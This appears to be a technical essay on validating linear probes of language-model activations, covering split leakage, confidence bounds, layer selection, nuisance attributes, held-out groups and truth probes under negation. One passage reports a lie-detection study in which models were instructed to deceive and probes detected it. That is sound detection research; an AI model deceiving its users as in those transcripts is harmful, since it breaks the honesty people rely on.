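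*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two such errors in an earlier version of the same paper. The data were pairs of replies to the same request, one of which a person had preferred. In that version, a probe on the difference between the two replies' activations scored 84.5%, while a probe on single replies scored 21.75%. Kirin took the contrast as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies.

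Both scores came from splitting by row. The first dataset contained each difference twice, once unchanged and once with its sign and label reversed. If a linear probe with no constant term gets one copy right, it must get the other right too, so training on one copy and testing on the other was close to testing on the training data. In the second dataset, 74% of test replies had a partner in the training set with the same conversation and the opposite label, and the probe tended to give them the partner's label. When each pair was kept on the same side of the split, the probes scored 61.5% and 54.9%, and Kirin withdrew the evidence for the claim about comparisons.

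In other experiments, the split barely matters. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that detect corrupted reasoning. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003, perhaps because knowing the problem does not reveal whether a given variant is corrupted.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used probes to predict what an ideal observer would infer about the hidden state of a random process from the sequence so far. This inference changes slowly, so neighbouring token positions are near-repeats, and a random split puts test positions between very similar training positions. The probes typically explained 98.6% of the variation with a random split and 97.6% on entirely separate sequences. For one process, however, performance on separate sequences fell steadily as one of the process's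 parameters increased, a trend that the random split had hidden.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, also found a leak that affected a secondary result more than the main one. Their probe reads a model's reasoning on a mathematics problem and predicts whether the answer will be right. When they split the data by reasoning attempt, 97.6% of test attempts shared a problem with training, but AUROC for the smaller of their two models was 0.817, against 0.814 when they split by problem. They also tested whether the probe misses failures caused by a single fatal step more often than failures that another attempt would fix. For the smaller model, the gap in miss rates after controls was 0.085 with the leak and 0.037 without it. They had decided beforehand to count only a gap above 0.08 as an effect, so the leak would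 have changed their conclusion for that model.

### Splitting by item

A good score on new versions of training items supports an information claim about those items and shows that the probe's predictions hold when the template or position changes. It is not evidence for a concept claim, because a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss can pass the same test. A good score may still be enough if the probe only has to handle a fixed list, such as recognising 200 particular statements however a user words them.

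For any broader claim, the researcher should split the data by item rather than by row, so that all versions of an item go to the same side. Kirin recommends splitting by whatever unit generated the rows and checking that no unit appears on both sides. The right unit is not always obvious. Tong and colleagues had no duplicate questions, but questions about the same scientist had enough in common to raise the score. Holding out a whole category, such as every question about chemists, is a different and stronger test.

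Repeats also make a result look more precise than it is. If the probe's errors on two versions of the same fact have correlation ρ, then testing m versions of each fact makes the variance of the measured accuracy 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with the same number of independent rows. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 8.2, so 2,000 test rows give about as much precision as 244 independent ones. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Kirin therefore calculates confidence intervals by resampling questions instead of individual answers. The code also checks that no question contributes answers to both training and test data.

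In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested lie-detection probes on statements that were not in the training data. For each of four language models, they had about 450 statements, each with 6 to 12 transcripts in which the model judged the statement after an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. They used 70% of the statements for training and 30% for testing. If they had split the transcripts at random, the same statement could have appeared in both sets, and a probe could have memorised which statements are true and recognised a lie by comparing the reply with the memorised answer. Splitting by statement rules this out, and AUROC still averaged 0.99 when the probes had the most data and full access to the models' layers.

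## New inputs from the same source

Researchers usually test a probe by splitting the data at random by item. The held-out inputs are new to the probe but come from the same source. A source is the process that produced the inputs and labels, including their topics, wording, author, context and labelling rule. For the truth probe, the source is the procedure the experimenter used to write and label her city statements. She can use the score on held-out statements to estimate, within a margin she can calculate, how accurate the probe would be on further statements written in the same way. She can't use even a good score to determine which feature of the statements the probe detects.

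### The margin of error

Suppose the probe labels 930 of 1,000 held-out statements correctly. Let p̂ = 0.93 be this test accuracy and p the accuracy over everything the source could produce. If the statements are independent draws from the source, and she fixed the probe before looking at them, each statement is like a toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n such tosses can be from p:

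P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives this and several related bounds by one route. For any positive λ, the chance that p − p̂ reaches ε is at most the mean of e^(λ(p − p̂)) divided by e^(λε). Since each toss counts as 0 or 1, that mean is at most e^(λ²/8n). Choosing λ = 4nε gives the smallest bound, e^(−2nε²), and the factor of 2 covers errors in the other direction. For 95% confidence, she sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for ε:

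ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

The probe's accuracy on the source is therefore between about 88.7% and 97.3%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged researchers to report a test-set bound with their classification results. Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it has to hold even for a probe that is right half the time, the case in which measured accuracy varies most. For a probe this accurate, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.3 from Hoeffding's bound.

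The number n counts independent items, so ten rewordings of one fact do not count as ten items. The formula also applies only to accuracy. AUROC averages over pairs, and pairs that share an item are not independent. With 500 positive and 500 negative examples, Hoeffding's method guarantees only the margin that 500 separate pairs would give, which is 0.061.

### Choosing a layer on the test set

A large language model may have 80 layers, and an experimenter who trains a probe on each may report only the best. If she picks it by its test score, the formula above no longer applies, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If all 80 probes perform at chance and their errors are independent, the highest score on 1,000 test items with balanced labels will still be about 54% on average.

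Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook, corrects for this with a union bound. The chance that at least one of M probes is off by more than ε is at most M times the chance for a single probe. For errors in either direction, this gives

ε = √(ln(2M/0.05) / 2n)

With 80 layers and 1,000 items, the margin widens from 0.043 to 0.064, and it grows slowly after that. If she also tried five token positions and ten training settings for each layer, M would be 4,000 and the margin 0.077. But M has to include every probe she compared on the test set, even those from a method she later dropped. Seldin warns that calling some data a test set does not make the estimate unbiased.

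Choosing the layer on other data is simpler and keeps the margin at 0.043. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by cross-validation, dividing the training set into five parts and scoring each part with a probe trained on the other four. Gorriz cautions that such scores are not independent, because the training sets overlap.

The practical effect of this choice varies. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 language models for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. Reporting the best of 12 layers, instead of choosing the layer on separate data, raised accuracy by at most 0.019. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), choosing on a separate split also changed the results very little. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes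 tend to get the same items right by chance, which limits the gain from picking the best layer.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a larger effect in models of electrical brain recordings. Choosing the layer by test score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it reversed the finding about whether an inner layer was better than the output layer. One of their test sets had only 159 recordings, from four people, so chance could have a large effect on its scores. In most of their datasets, the validation and test recordings also came from different people, so some of the difference may arise because the best layer for the validation recordings was not the best for the test recordings.

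However carefully she chooses the layer, the bound applies only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Seldin's example of a violation is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter. Testing the truth probe on a million city statements would shrink the margin to about 0.001, but would not show how accurate the probe is on statements about chemistry.

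### From accuracy to a concept

To get from a held-out score to the claim that the probe detects truth, even just in city statements, the experimenter needs three premises:

1. The probe labels nearly all the held-out statements correctly.
2. The statements are independent draws from the source, and she did not use them to train or choose the probe.
3. In this source, nothing except truth predicts the label.

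She can observe the score and control the sampling. The weak premise is that only truth predicts the label. A nuisance attribute is a property that is distinct from the target concept but correlated with it in the data. Familiar word pairing is one such attribute for the truth probe.

*Competency Problems* (2021) similarly requires that no single feature in a language dataset, such as a word, carry any information about the label, and it treats every such correlation as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, analysed this proposal with a small artificial grammar and concluded that individual features correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances. Someone who knows the subject then has to decide which correlations are a problem. If Eisenstein is right, the third premise is false for almost any real source, and a researcher can at most rule out particular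 nuisance attributes.

One way to look for shortcuts is to predict the label without the activations of the model under study. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that sees only the word frequencies of each scenario. The probes outperformed this classifier at most layers in three of the five models. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that predicts when a 70-billion-parameter model's replies will go off course, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 using the activations of a small model that had produced none of those replies, so much of the signal was probably in the prompts. Acharya and colleagues compared probes for letter counts with predictors that saw only simple properties of the word, such as its length. The probes did not clearly beat these predictors until the researchers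 chose examples in which such properties did not help predict the count.

A baseline can only rule out the features it includes. Showing that the concept is easy to read doesn't rule out other features either, because a probe may use a nuisance attribute even when the concept alone would be enough. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen for probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty on its weights tends towards the same solution when it can separate the classes perfectly.

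Here is a small case. Let each activation have two entries, one for the concept and one for the nuisance attribute. Half of the positive examples are at (1, 1) and half at (3, −1), and the negative examples are their mirror images at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The concept entry alone separates the classes perfectly. The nuisance entry has the right sign only half the time, so by itself its sign is no better than a guess. A probe that reads only the concept has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both entries equally has a margin of

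(1 + 1)/√2 = (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41

which is the largest possible, so this is the probe that training finds. The nuisance attribute helps on the examples closest to the boundary, and the others are far enough away to absorb the harm. Both probes classify every new input from this source correctly. But if someone changes only the nuisance entry of (1, 1), giving (1, −1), the score of the equal-weights probe falls to zero, and it can no longer tell which class the example belongs to.

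In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show that a probe can beat chance without being trained on any example of its concept. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on an image classifier's activations and collected 50 pictures without a horse that the probe wrongly labelled as horses. They then trained a new probe with those pictures as its positive examples. On real pictures with and without the concept, the new probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for chance. The two probes for a concept also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

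They attribute much of the ordinary probes' success to spurious correlations. That may go too far, because a picture mistaken for a horse could show a cow, which shares features with horses. Still, the 74% shows that a probe can score well on a concept after learning only from things that resemble or accompany it.

### Two perfect scores

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, reduces the problem to two formulas. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe outputs T. Another outputs T + aN, where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, the scores are:

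| Service | Food | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |

Under either formula, every review with good service scores above every review with bad service, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting a review to praise the food instead of criticising it raises T + 0.5N by 0.5 and leaves T unchanged. More test data would not distinguish the probes, because their AUROCs would be equal even on an infinite sample. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented the general problem in fields from medical imaging to genomics, where models with equally good held-out scores behaved very differently in use.

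Comparing inputs that differ in N but have the same T does separate T from T + 0.5N. Among reviews that praise the service, T is always 1, while T + 0.5N is higher when the food is good too. Psychologists call this discriminant evidence. A test of one trait may correlate with a test of another if the traits are correlated, but its scores should not vary with the other trait once the first is held constant.

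### Klein's experiment

Klein tested how much real probes with equal accuracy differ in this respect, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it and four combinations of target and nuisance attribute. For each combination, Klein fitted 70 kinds of linear probe on samples of 2,000 texts. The kinds differed in layer, training method and the method's settings. In the main condition, the nuisance attribute matched the target in 90% of the training texts.

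The key measurement used edits that change the nuisance attribute and leave the target unchanged. For the restaurant reviews, the edits came from an existing dataset written by crowd workers. For the other texts, a language model made the edits, for example by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Two language models then judged each edit without knowing which text was the original, and Klein kept only the edits both accepted. The measure is the average shift in the probe's score in the direction the training correlation predicts, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net effect, and a value of 1 means the edits move the score, on average, as far as a change of target class does.

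The table gives the range of shifts among the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, to within 0.01.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance attribute | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
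| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

The best service probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966. In probes with equally high AUROCs, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the service score at least halfway to the other class. AUROC did not predict which probes shifted more. Among the more accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting.

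Checking that a probe responds to its target did not help either. Edits that changed the opinion of the service instead moved all the service probes with near-best AUROC by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, while food edits moved the same probes by −0.10 to 0.89 of the gap.

### What decorrelated training changed

Klein also trained probes on data in which the nuisance attribute matched the target only half the time, as it would by chance. The average shifts then fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both kinds of Amazon edit. This suggests that the correlation in the probes' training data caused most of the effect.

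Comparing two nuisance attributes in the same Amazon reviews provides a further check. Negation occurs naturally in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. If the probes had picked up natural associations, negation should have affected them more than the first person did. Instead, under the same artificial 90% correlation, the typical shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

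The problem was harder to fix in the restaurant reviews. After decorrelated training, near-best Qwen probes still had average shifts of 0.02 to 0.28, and larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in these averages. A food edit typically moved a service score by 0.25 of the class gap in either direction, compared with 0.06 for a control edit that replaced neutral words with synonyms, though the food edits were also larger. In these models' activations, the direction that separates good from bad service is close to the one that separates good from bad food, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. According to Klein, this is why probes for service can respond to food even when the two are uncorrelated in the training data.

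Decorrelation also lowered the best AUROC for service in Qwen from 0.966 to 0.924, though this doesn't necessarily mean the probe was worse. Klein weighted the test data to match the training correlation, so in the 90% condition a probe could gain AUROC by relying on the food, which is the same dependence that the edits exposed.

### Choosing a more selective probe

A researcher who has only correlated data can still choose among her probes more carefully if she has labels for the nuisance attribute. Klein compared the usual rule, which picks the probe with the highest AUROC on development data, with one that picks the probe with the highest AUROC on conflicting cases only, such as good service with bad food. In the noise-free example, T + 0.5N would also pass this second test. Real scores overlap, so the nuisance attribute's influence puts some conflicting cases in the wrong order, which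 lowers the AUROC.

Klein also added probes trained after erasing the directions in which texts with the same target label but different nuisance labels differ on average. Each cell below gives the shift of the selected probe for Qwen, then Gemma.

| Setting | Highest AUROC | Best on conflicting cases | Best on conflicting cases, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
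| Occupation / gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Opinion / negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Opinion / first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

The average loss of AUROC was at most 0.012 without the erased probes and 0.007 with them. These losses are small, but even the best choice for Qwen left a shift of 0.34 in the service score. Klein also tried picking the probe that depended least on the nuisance attribute within each target class, but this was less reliable and increased the shift for negation.

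An appendix reports a fifth setting, toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance attribute. The judges rejected most of the edits because swapping the group often changed the comment's claim. The conflicting cases need no edits, and on those the near-best probes did worse than chance. They tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

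### How far the result reaches

The edits are the weakest part of the experiment. The two judges agreed only poorly to moderately, and people had labelled only the restaurant reviews. By those human labels, 94% of the accepted pairs were correct. Two other language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as faulty, often because the new wording changed the strength of the opinion. The choice of filter matters most for the main result. Near-best Qwen probes had shifts of 0.46 to 0.89 on accepted restaurant edits, and 0.61 to 1.15 when every restaurant edit was included. The ranking of the probes hardly changed, so the finding that they differ is more reliable than any particular figure.

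The 90% correlation is realistic for the biographies, in which 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women. It is somewhat high for the restaurant reviews and artificial for the first person. Klein studied only linear probes on two mid-sized models, and the edits show which features of the text affect a score, but not how the model uses that information. Each test also covers only one named attribute, so a service probe unaffected by the food might still be affected by the price or the length of the review.

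### The claim a random split supports

The readout labels 930 of 1,000 held-out statements correctly, so the experimenter can make the availability claim for this source, with an accuracy of 93% give or take 4 points. This result doesn't show whether the readout uses truth, familiar word pairings or both. She can narrow this down by testing true statements with unfamiliar pairings and false ones with familiar pairings, if her source contains any. If every true statement has a familiar pairing and every false one an unfamiliar pairing, which is called aliasing, no test on this source can separate truth from familiarity.

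For some purposes the availability claim is enough. A website sorting more reviews from the same source by service can use either T or T + 0.5N, since both put them in the right order. But if a restaurant hires a better cook and keeps the same waiters, T + 0.5N would misleadingly raise its service score.

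## Whole groups of inputs held out within one source

If the experimenter splits her city statements at random and tests the probe on a statement about Lyon, the training set will usually include statements about Marseille and Toulouse. If most of her statements mentioning France happen to be true, the probe can raise its score by recognising the word "France". She can prevent this by keeping every statement about France out of training and testing the probe only on those statements.

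France is then a held-out group, a whole category within one source that is missing from the training data. Researchers usually hold out each group in turn, train a new probe on the others, and average the scores. This test is generally harder than a random split but easier than testing on statements that someone else collected, because the author, wording and labelling rule stay the same.

### Why "the same population" depends on the grouping

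If the training data has no statements about France, "Lyon is in France" comes from the same population as that data when the population is defined as statements about cities, but not when it is defined as statements about the countries in the training set. The statement also belongs to many other categories, such as short sentences and sentences without "not". The experimenter could hold out any of these categories, and the scores might differ greatly, as they did when Madan and colleagues split the same photographs at random and then by colour.

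A researcher has to choose the grouping based on the rival explanation she wants to test, because the data alone don't determine it. If she suspects that the probe has learned something separate about each country, she should hold out countries. If she suspects that it detects familiar word pairings, holding out France won't help, because "Lyon" and "France" are as familiar a pair as any in the training set. Negated sentences are a better test, since "Lyon is not in France" contains the familiar pair but is false.

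The grouping also changes the sample size. For a claim about new countries, the n in the sampling bound is the number of countries, so 1,000 statements about ten countries are a sample of only ten.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used held-out groups to check their probing results. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. They used the same method to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, and to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books were released, and when news headlines were published.

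They scored the probes with R², which compares the squared errors with those of always predicting the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. On a random split, probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for historical figures.

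Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a model without any map could produce the same result. Suppose the activations contain a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could then compute

latitude = 46 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan) − 25 × (in Australia) + …

and place every city near the middle of its country. The model would represent only country membership, and the probe would have learned the geography from its labels. A random split cannot expose this, because nearly every test city has compatriots in the training set from which the probe can learn the right number.

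Holding out a whole country can test whether the model represents more about a place's location than which country it is in. If no training place is in France, the "in France" feature is always zero in training, and the penalty in ridge regression keeps its weight at zero. If the model had only country features, the probe would predict the same location for every held-out country.

### Held-out countries and centuries

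Gurnee and Tegmark scored individual predictions by proximity error, the fraction of entities whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position is. If the probe places Lyon 300 km from its true position, and the predictions for 2,000 of 40,000 places fall within 300 km of Lyon's true position, the proximity error is 0.05. Random guessing gives 0.5. The measure accounts for how densely places are packed, since a 500 km miss matters more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

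They compared the probe's error on each group when the training data included some of its members with the error when it included none. They repeated this with entities grouped by type, such as cities or natural landmarks, because a probe might also be combining separate latitude features for each type. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama-2-70B.

| Dataset | Group | Group in training | Group held out | Type in training | Type held out |
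|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films, books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

For dates, leaving out a century, decade or year made little difference to the error. For places, the error rose much more, and in New York it came close to chance. When one type of item was left out, the error rose most among songs, films and books. The rank correlation for these works stayed high, so the probe still put them in roughly the right order but shifted the dates of the unfamiliar type.

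When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the held-out countries, the probe had placed them in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right location. They called this "weak evidence" that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They also acknowledged that the model might have yes-or-no features for regions that cross borders.

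A few broad regional features might be enough to produce the average proximity error of 0.164. Nearly 30% of the places are in Europe, so a probe that put every held-out European country in the middle of the continent would have an error below about 0.3 for those countries, and far below it for central ones. The average is still good evidence against features for countries alone.

### Word vectors as a baseline

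Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which nobody would credit with a model of the world. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the other words it tends to occur with in a large collection of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on these averages. On a random split, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, depending on the set of vectors. Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, reached 0.87 and 0.78.

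An average of word vectors cannot distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each tied to one known place or person. These reached 0.79 for latitude and longitude and 0.80 for year of death, against about 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same items. The comparison favours the article vectors in one respect, because their entities are already identified, while Llama-2 has to identify them from their names. The article vectors and the place names also both come from Wikipedia.

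Much of Llama-2's advantage lay in assigning places to the right country. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor given only each place's true country would reach an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These values are higher than those of any of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, so the probes' high R² could in principle come from country membership alone. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

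However, another of Barenholtz's tests shows that the model encodes more than country membership. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from country membership, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its within-country correlations were 0.55 and 0.53, higher than before, probably because the original probe had used most of its capacity to separate countries. Features for provinces or regions could still explain these correlations.

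Barenholtz then held out each of five continents in turn and, for historical figures, each of five periods in which about equal numbers of them died. GloVe and Word2Vec are sets of word vectors, and Pythia-2.8B is another language model. Where a cell has two numbers, they are R² for latitude and longitude.

| Representation | Places, random split | Continent held out | Deaths, random split | Period held out |
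|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48, 0.55 | −0.52, −0.89 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56, 0.60 | −0.40, −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75, 0.79 | −0.31, −0.74 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.89 | −0.22, −0.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

On a held-out continent, every probe did worse than always predicting the average. On held-out periods, probes on the language models kept some accuracy, while probes on the word vectors kept none.

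Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even of entities the probe has not seen, cannot distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words, but does not claim that language models lack world models. The paper recommends that researchers report results from word vectors alongside every such probe, and look for cases where word associations would give the wrong answer, such as a place whose location differs from what its name and neighbours suggest.

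The argument seems right about decoding, but it isn't evidence against a map. A language model learns geography from text, so it would build any map from word associations, and we should expect some overlap with word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark also found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B that tracks release dates, and when they fixed its value, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. Barenholtz places such interventions outside the scope of the comparison. This one supports the claim that the model uses that neuron, but it doesn't settle whether the model represents the dates on a timeline or as a set of loosely ordered eras.

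### Between the training groups and beyond them

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes performed well on a held-out century, while Barenholtz's performed badly on held-out periods. The two studies used different measures, but the position of the held-out groups also matters. Predicting a group between training groups is interpolation, and predicting one outside their range is extrapolation. A held-out century usually has training centuries on both sides, whereas two of Barenholtz's five periods are at the ends of the range, where the typical errors were much larger. The table gives the median error in years.

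| Period held out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 337 |
| Random split, all periods | 174 | 101 |

In the three middle periods, both probes did about as well as on a random split. GloVe's success there suggests that interpolation doesn't require embeddings to encode much of a timeline. Texts about someone who died in 1500 share vocabulary with texts about people who died in 1350 and 1650, so a probe that mixes these associations will predict a date in between.

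Extrapolation is a much stricter test. A probe trained on deaths up to 1814 has had little chance to learn what twentieth-century vocabulary implies about dates. Regression on noisy inputs also pulls predictions towards the training average, which distorts them most at the ends of the range. The model may therefore have a timeline even if the probe fails to extrapolate, especially if the timeline is curved in activation space and the probe fits a straight line.

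The same pattern appears when whole continents are held out. When the probe for Llama-2-7B was trained without the Americas, which lie west of nearly everything else in the dataset, its median longitude error there was 152 degrees. For Africa, which has training places to both the east and the west, the error was 17 degrees. Even the result for Africa may not mean much, since the continent is only about 70 degrees wide and always guessing its middle would do roughly as well.

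Topics and sentence forms have no natural order, but a similar distinction applies. If the attribute that defines the held-out group varied in training, the probe could learn its effect, but if it had only one value in training, the probe has to extrapolate.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Negation is a case of this kind. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained truth probes on LLaMA-30B, an earlier model from Meta, using statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Their probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers. When they held out one topic at a time, accuracy was 69% to 88%, although each figure is the best of ten training runs. (A seventh topic, capitals, reached 97%, but it overlapped heavily with cities.)

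They then negated some of the held-out statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy at three of the model's 60 layers. For the last row of each topic, the training data also included that topic's affirmative statements and negated statements from the other topic.

| Test statements | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
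| Facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, extended training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, extended training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so chance accuracy was about 50%, and five of the six results without extended training were below it. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong about the negated version of every statement it had classified correctly. The probes got 37% to 41% right, which is between that figure and chance. This suggests that they relied largely, but not entirely, on something that negation leaves unchanged.

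Levinstein and Herrmann took the poor results after extended training as further evidence that the probes had not found truth. But the extended training included the affirmative version of every negated test statement, with the opposite label. A probe that memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to classify the negated version as true as well, much as near-copies with opposite labels pushed Yen's probe below chance. The first test avoided this problem by leaving the whole topic out of training, so it is better evidence.

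### A two-dimensional account

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation for the failure. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They model the activation as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. The product τp is +1 whenever the statement would be true without its "not". For both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan" it is −1, so it records whether Paris and Japan belong together.

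In affirmative statements p is always +1, so τ and τp are equal in every training example. This is aliasing, and the probe has no way to tell truth from belonging together. It will tend to use both directions, with weights close to t_G + t_P. For negated statements, true and false differ by 2(t_G − t_P), so going from a false one to a true one changes the score by

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

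If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative, and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each fact appeared in true and false versions, both affirmative and negated, and all four stayed on the same side of the split. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. The general direction, estimated from both forms, reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

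Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional structure in several models, and their classifier, trained on both forms, reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. In *Social Priors* (2026), the general direction for the larger Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 1 within each form. These results show that one direction can work for both forms when the training data contains both, but not that the direction represents only truth. A reader of a summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether t_G might be a combination of other features. The reply was that the experiments could not rule this out, but that t_G had also worked on topics and statement types outside the training data.

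### Probe or model?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failure on negation comes more from the language model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference. According to Bao and colleagues, the affirmative direction is closer to the general one in more capable models, so these models don't need a special method to separate the two.

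The criterion for success was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. But the negated test statements were about the same facts as the training statements, with the labels reversed, so memorisation may have made the weaker models look worse than they are.

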